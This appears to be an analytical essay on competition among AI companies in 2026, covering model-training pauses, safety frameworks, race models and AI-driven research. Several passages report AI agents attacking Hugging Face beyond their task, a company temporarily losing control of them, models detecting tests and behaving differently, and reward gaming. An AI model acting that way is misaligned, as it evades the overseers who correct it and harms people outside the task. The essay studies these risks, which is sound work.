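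Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify. A company that decides case by case whether to pause can cancel a pause as easily as it announced it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. Amodei writes that it called for industry-wide steps similar to his proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company still sets its own pace.

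### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a pretraining delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research. ABC News reports that the company will extend the pretraining delay if its safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

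Amodei said the training delay was mainly to give the company time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Landymore (2026) quotes him in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* as saying the decision was proactive and did not follow a particular security incident. The delay differed in this respect from OpenAI's pause in September.

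Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety measures improved. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Five days after the announcements, it was too early to tell whether any rival had changed speed.

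Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If companies learn that shareholders will tolerate a delay, they may be less afraid to announce one. But share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic gave up little if the AI Futures Project is right that this delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

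### Company rules about rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

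The idea fits the models of racing well, because a careful rival has less reason to skimp on safety when racing a developer that doesn't mind losing to it. The two teams can also share their safety work.

OpenAI has to decide for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for its promise to apply. If two companies each think they are the more careful one, neither will stop. The promise is also harder to keep now than in 2018, because OpenAI has investors and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for superintelligence and still competing.

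The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions for dangerous models, deal mainly with careless rivals.

| Framework | How a rival's conduct can change the company's precautions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the change in risk, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the danger, and stay more protective than the rival. |
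| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic expects to delay a model if it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. It does not promise to hold back alone if its rivals are level. |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google DeepMind's adoption of some precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |

OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios. The February version of Anthropic's own framework replaced an earlier promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace of development.

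A company has some reason to relax its precautions against misuse when a rival has none. Suppose criminals can choose between two equally capable models, and the rival's filters stop only half of their attempts. They will use the rival's model, so the careful company prevents little crime by improving its own filters from 90 to 99 percent.

The same reasoning fails if a model might escape its developer's control. If each of two companies has a 4 percent chance of losing control of its model, the chance that at least one does is 7.8 percent. If one company halves its own risk, that chance falls to 5.9 percent, even if the other company's risk stays the same. A careless rival should therefore affect a safety-focused developer's filters against misuse more than its precautions against losing control.

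### Amodei's argument for pacing

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not offer to slow down before others did.

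Amodei's essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and gives two reasons to slow down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

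He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. In 2023, when people first called for a pause, he thought pausing made little sense because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study.

The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed with government support, and democracies would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two require others to act.

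In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turns these ideas into principles for legislation. The government could block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of this rule. Amodei is therefore willing for Anthropic to accept a small competitive disadvantage on its own, but wants a law before it accepts a larger one.

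Amodei also claims that Anthropic's example already changes its rivals' behaviour. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to influence competitors without slowing anyone down. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he gives no count of cases and no comparison with practices that recruits did not mention. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

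The evidence for an effect on speed is weaker. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, but a company that approves of a common rule gives up nothing until someone enforces it.

### Critics of Amodei's plan

Some critics want Anthropic to stop completely, whatever its rivals do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If Anthropic were six generations of models away from losing the ability to stop its AI, a 14-day wait per generation would add only 84 days, even if all progress ceased during each wait. Häggström objects above all to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt longer waits unless his competitors do too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing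 so, unconditionally.

That principle supports a company stopping alone only if that delays the disaster. It would if each company adds its own danger, as Gan assumes, but not if a rival would soon build an equally dangerous system. Supporters of stopping alone call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and hope that a leading company's sacrifice would alarm governments into acting. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it. No leading AI company has tried it, so its effect on governments is unknown. A company could give this warning only once, and might have much less influence afterwards if its rivals carried on.

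The AI Futures Project wants an early pause too, but as the first step in negotiations with China. Lifland supports Amodei's waiting periods and thinks they should be longer, but he disagrees with Amodei about how to set the pace. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland puts more trust in limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. He argues that because the science of risk assessment is still so poor, decisions to block a particular model will involve contested judgements. A limit on compute avoids some of those disputes, though it also restricts research that may be harmless.

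Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Anthropic, the company making the proposal. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was winning the race and still planned to sell shares. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that it could revise them whenever they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about evaluators inside companies. If Anthropic's funders pay them well, they are not independent, and if they earn far less than the staff around them, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can do similar work only because the government requires banks to accept them.

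Amodei partly answers Karpf's doubt in his second essay. He wants the law to require the evaluators, leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and let states pass stricter rules. Those proposals would bind Anthropic too. But the doubt still applies to the 14-day wait and the training delay, because Anthropic can end either one when it likes. A leading developer also has a commercial reason to favour a common limit on speed, because the limit could help it stay ahead. The limit may still be a good idea, but that commercial interest is a reason for somebody else to design and enforce it.

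Others doubt that slowing down is necessary or possible. The Internet Governance Project (2026) has published research disputing that recursive self-improvement will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If this research is right, Amodei's first reason for slowing down is much weaker, but his second isn't, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without building successors. The Council on Foreign Relations takes self-improving AI seriously but thinks the race can't slow down, because Anthropic's conditions amount to an extremely complex form of arms control.

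OpenAI's essay gives another reason for caution about slowdowns, which is that competition gives people a choice of AI systems and helps prevent any one company from becoming too powerful. This is a stronger objection to rules that stop competitors from catching up than to a delay by the leading company, since a delay gives competitors a chance to catch up.

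## Where the comparison with a race fails for AI

Most models of races assume one prize, one winner and fixed rules. AI companies compete hard, but their competition differs from these models in several ways. The table lists the main assumptions, how well each fits AI in late 2026, and whether the mismatch gives a safety-focused developer more reason to speed up or hold back.

| Assumption | Fit with AI | What the mismatch favours |
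|---|---|---|
| One success ends the race | Poor so far | Holding back |
| The winner shuts out its rivals | Poor so far | Holding back, unless a few months alone allow valuable protective work |
| The winner controls what it has built | Uncertain | Holding back |
| Each project advances on its own | Poor | Holding back capability research and sharing safety findings |
| Research effort is equally productive throughout | Weakening | Staying near the front, and slowing automated research |
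| Safety work needs only time and money | Partial | Reaching a useful model, then pausing |
| The rules stay fixed | Poor | Helping governments make good rules |
| Rivals are trying to win | Good for companies, disputed for countries | Checking what a rival wants before racing it |
| Each project bears only part of the danger it creates | Good | No change |

### A finish line

A patent race ends with the discovery, but AI companies release one model after another, so a company that loses one round can win the next. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. One of them, Argon, tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in independent testing.

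If companies can recover like this, a developer loses less by holding back one model. It also has little hope of always keeping a careless rival out of first place. Even with a 90 percent chance of being first to each new level of capability, it would have only a 35 percent chance of being first ten times in a row. (This treats the rounds as independent. In practice a leader starts the next round ahead, which improves its chances.)

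One step might still be decisive, and the most likely candidate is AI that can do AI research by itself. In June 2026 Google DeepMind researchers published a position paper, *From AGI to ASI*, on how AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence. Mentat, a site that summarises AI papers, lists the paper's four routes: more computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, AI that improves itself, and large groups of human-level AIs working together. *From AGI to ASI* considers a long series of ordinary-looking steps more likely but does not rule out runaway acceleration. A developer that expects a decisive step should care mainly about its position when that step comes, and being first with every earlier model matters only if it improves that position.

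### An exclusive prize

A patent gives the winner of a race a legal right to keep others out. In AI, by contrast, rivals usually match the leader's current capability within months, so a careful developer that reaches a capability first mostly gains a few months as the only one that has it.

Superintelligence might be different. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the argument that superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest, perhaps by finding and destroying an enemy's missile submarines or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and other analysts expect espionage to quickly erase any advantage.

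Even an exclusive prize wouldn't simply favour speed. A company that is losing a patent race can spend more or quit, but a country that fears permanent defeat can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China or the United States would do this, since both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A leader could therefore be in most danger of attack just before it won.

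### Keeping control of the winning system

Unlike the winner of a patent race, which owns an invention it can control, a company that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, in which case it would gain nothing from winning.

Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can also see what a system does in training but not why, so it may behave differently in new situations. Many recent models can detect when people are testing them, and some change their behaviour. A system with the wrong goals could do great harm without being hostile, by using up resources that people need.

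Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, concluded that nobody could be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. OpenAI temporarily lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but so far the leading companies have kept their models and the revenue from them.

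The danger of losing control of AI lowers the value of winning, but it may not stop a selfish company from hurrying. Suppose a company has an even chance of beating a careless rival, and a 20 percent risk of losing control if it wins. Doubling its speed raises its chance of winning to two thirds. If the company cares only about winning and keeping control, it gains by hurrying as long as its risk of losing control stays below 40 percent. If the rival's risk is also 40 percent, a company that hurries until its own risk reaches that level raises the overall risk from 30 to 40 percent, with no better chance of winning and keeping control. A safety-focused developer should stop accepting more risk well before then.

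Some people see this danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America use some of it for safety when the work became most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use the lead for safety. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. A company whose investors expect it to make money from its lead may not use that lead for safety either.

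### Separate tracks

In the classic models, a firm that speeds up affects its rivals only through their chances of winning. In AI, the firm's work can also make its rivals' research easier. Suppose a careless rival would develop a dangerous capability by itself in month 12. A developer that would also have taken 12 months speeds up and gets there in month 6. The rival then needs only four months to copy it, so it has the capability in month 10, two months earlier than it would have by itself. Speeding up lowers the overall danger only if the developer's protective work during its four-month lead makes up for the rival's earlier arrival and for having six fewer months of safety research before the capability first exists.

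Companies can copy each other only to a limited extent because they keep their training methods secret, but even a published measurement of progress can help a rival. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining progress. He acknowledged that it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

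A developer that slows its capability research also slows a follower that mostly copies it, as in Gan's two-country example. Sharing safety findings can make that follower's systems safer.

### AI that helps build AI

Patent-race models usually assume that a given amount of research effort is equally productive throughout the race. AI now does some of the research that produces better AI, so a company with a better model may also advance faster.

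By mid-2026, AI could do long stretches of this work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. In June, Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major new ideas, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

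In experiments published in July 2026, AI agents had more trouble with whole research projects. They could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research. A second model running in different software failed in the same ways.

Google's statements about how much AI is speeding up its AI research seem to conflict. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

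Both statements could be true. AI may contribute a lot to each new model without making progress faster overall, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The later models may also have benefited more than Argon did. But the October finding came from a formal assessment, while the November remark came from an interview about a successful run of releases, so the assessment deserves more weight as evidence about overall speed.

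The strongest sign of a recent acceleration comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed Pachocki's figures for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would have suggested that the decline would slow.

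The figures don't show that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. The company may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it already had. The commenter treats this as the explanation that others must improve on, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

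Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use extra output, the text they generate while working on a task, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

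Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, which coincided with models that reason at length before answering and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The evidence to early December 2026 shows AI doing more of the research, but its effect on the overall pace is still hard to separate from other causes.

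If AI does speed up its own development, a lead becomes more valuable even if it doesn't lengthen. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and each uses only its own models for research. However fast progress becomes, the follower reaches each point six months after the leader. But if capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower on any given date, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. The lead would lengthen only if the leader had some further advantage, such as the extra customers and infrastructure in RAND's simulations. It would shorten if the leader sold its best model and the follower could use that model for research.

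This is the best reason in the table for a careful developer to stay near the front. But the same acceleration would leave people less time to check each model before it helped to build the next. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Such limits would let a developer slow automated research without falling behind, if its rivals kept to them.

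### Safety work that needs advanced models

Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at a fixed speed regardless of what the firms build, but AI researchers can't study some dangers until a model is capable enough to show them. For example, a model can't behave differently in tests until it can recognise them. Likewise, METR and OpenAI had a real case to investigate in the Hugging Face break-in, which weaker models might never have produced.

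Some safety research needs an advanced model, which gives a developer a reason to build a model worth studying and then pause. It is a much weaker reason to be first, because safety researchers can test a rival's model once it is public and look inside open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. They do need a company's cooperation to study its most advanced models before release. Other work, such as protecting model weights from theft, can start without an advanced model.

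### Governments that can change the rules

A government decision can suddenly take away a company's lead. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that on June 26, 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners while a US export-control directive still kept Claude Fable 5 from the public. Governments can also help competitors that are behind. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to send H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

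A government could also take over a leading project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Other proposals would put advanced AI research under an international monopoly, similar to American plans for atomic energy after the Second World War.

A government takeover of the project matters because a careful developer might build the technology and then lose control over how carefully it is used. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent if the developer wins and stays in charge, and 40 percent if a careless rival wins. If there is a 30 percent chance that a government as careless as the rival takes over the developer's project, the risk after the developer wins is 26 percent. The benefit of beating the rival then falls from 20 percentage points to 14. A possible takeover by a government more careful than the developer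 would raise the benefit instead.

A small lead is therefore less secure than it looks, and a developer may gain more by helping governments make good rules. It can show officials what its models can do, let outsiders check its claims, and develop ways to tell whether others are complying. Even officials who want to slow a rival country down will hesitate to accept an agreement nobody can verify.

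### Talk that can start a race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that calling AI development a race could be dangerous even if the race wasn't real. Hagendorff takes up their warning in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), arguing that such talk makes precautions, dialogue and cooperation less likely. In the models, each firm does best by matching its rival when the danger is moderate, so convincing each that the other is racing can be enough to make them race.

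Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the warning to the United States and China in 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him calling the story of their race for global dominance largely a fiction, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He argues that almost only Western commentators and companies promote the story, and that many of them profit from it through investment or lighter regulation. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of OpenAI, which has opposed some copyright rules on the grounds that they would hurt America's chances against China.

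Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they think the United States isn't racing consistently either, since it exports advanced chips. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

A claim can be true even if people profit from it, and there is some evidence for this one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China plan to invest one trillion yuan, and a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. This evidence shows that China takes AI seriously as an industry and a security matter, but not that it is trying to build superintelligence first. American intentions are plainer. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and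 the government's AI Action Plan calls winning the race "imperative".

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (*Time*, 2023), the researcher Katja Grace compares AI developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. If one of them sprints, the ice may break under everyone, so each may do best to walk carefully even if others run. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

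Whether Grace is right depends on how much danger one developer's speed adds and how much the developers think it adds. In the first section's example, two slow firms split a market worth 100 and face a 10 percent chance of disaster, while a firm that goes fast alone gets 80 if there is no disaster. A selfish firm gains by going fast unless it expects that to raise the chance of disaster above about 44 percent. If the firm also counts 1,000 of damage to outsiders, that threshold drops to 12.5 percent. So a safety-focused developer may be on thin ice, as Grace describes, while its rivals believe they are in an ordinary race.

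### The competition that remains

AI companies, mainly American ones, are racing each other, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts this. Google's four releases in five weeks were a sharp change from its earlier pace. OpenAI led its launch of GPT-5.6 Sol with a record coding-test score of 88.8, compared with 88.0 for its previous model and lower scores for the public Claude and Gemini models. The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Anthropic co-founder Clark reprinted in his newsletter, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Companies that believe this have a strong reason to worry about who gets there first, whether or not they are right.

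Race models are most useful for AI where they deal with incentives. AI companies watch each other, have more to lose by delaying when a rival is close, and each bear only part of the harm that their haste could cause. These results hold even without a finish line or a prize that only one company can win. The results about discouraging a rival until it quits are much less useful, because a company that falls behind can copy the leader, sell the second-best AI system and try again with the next one.
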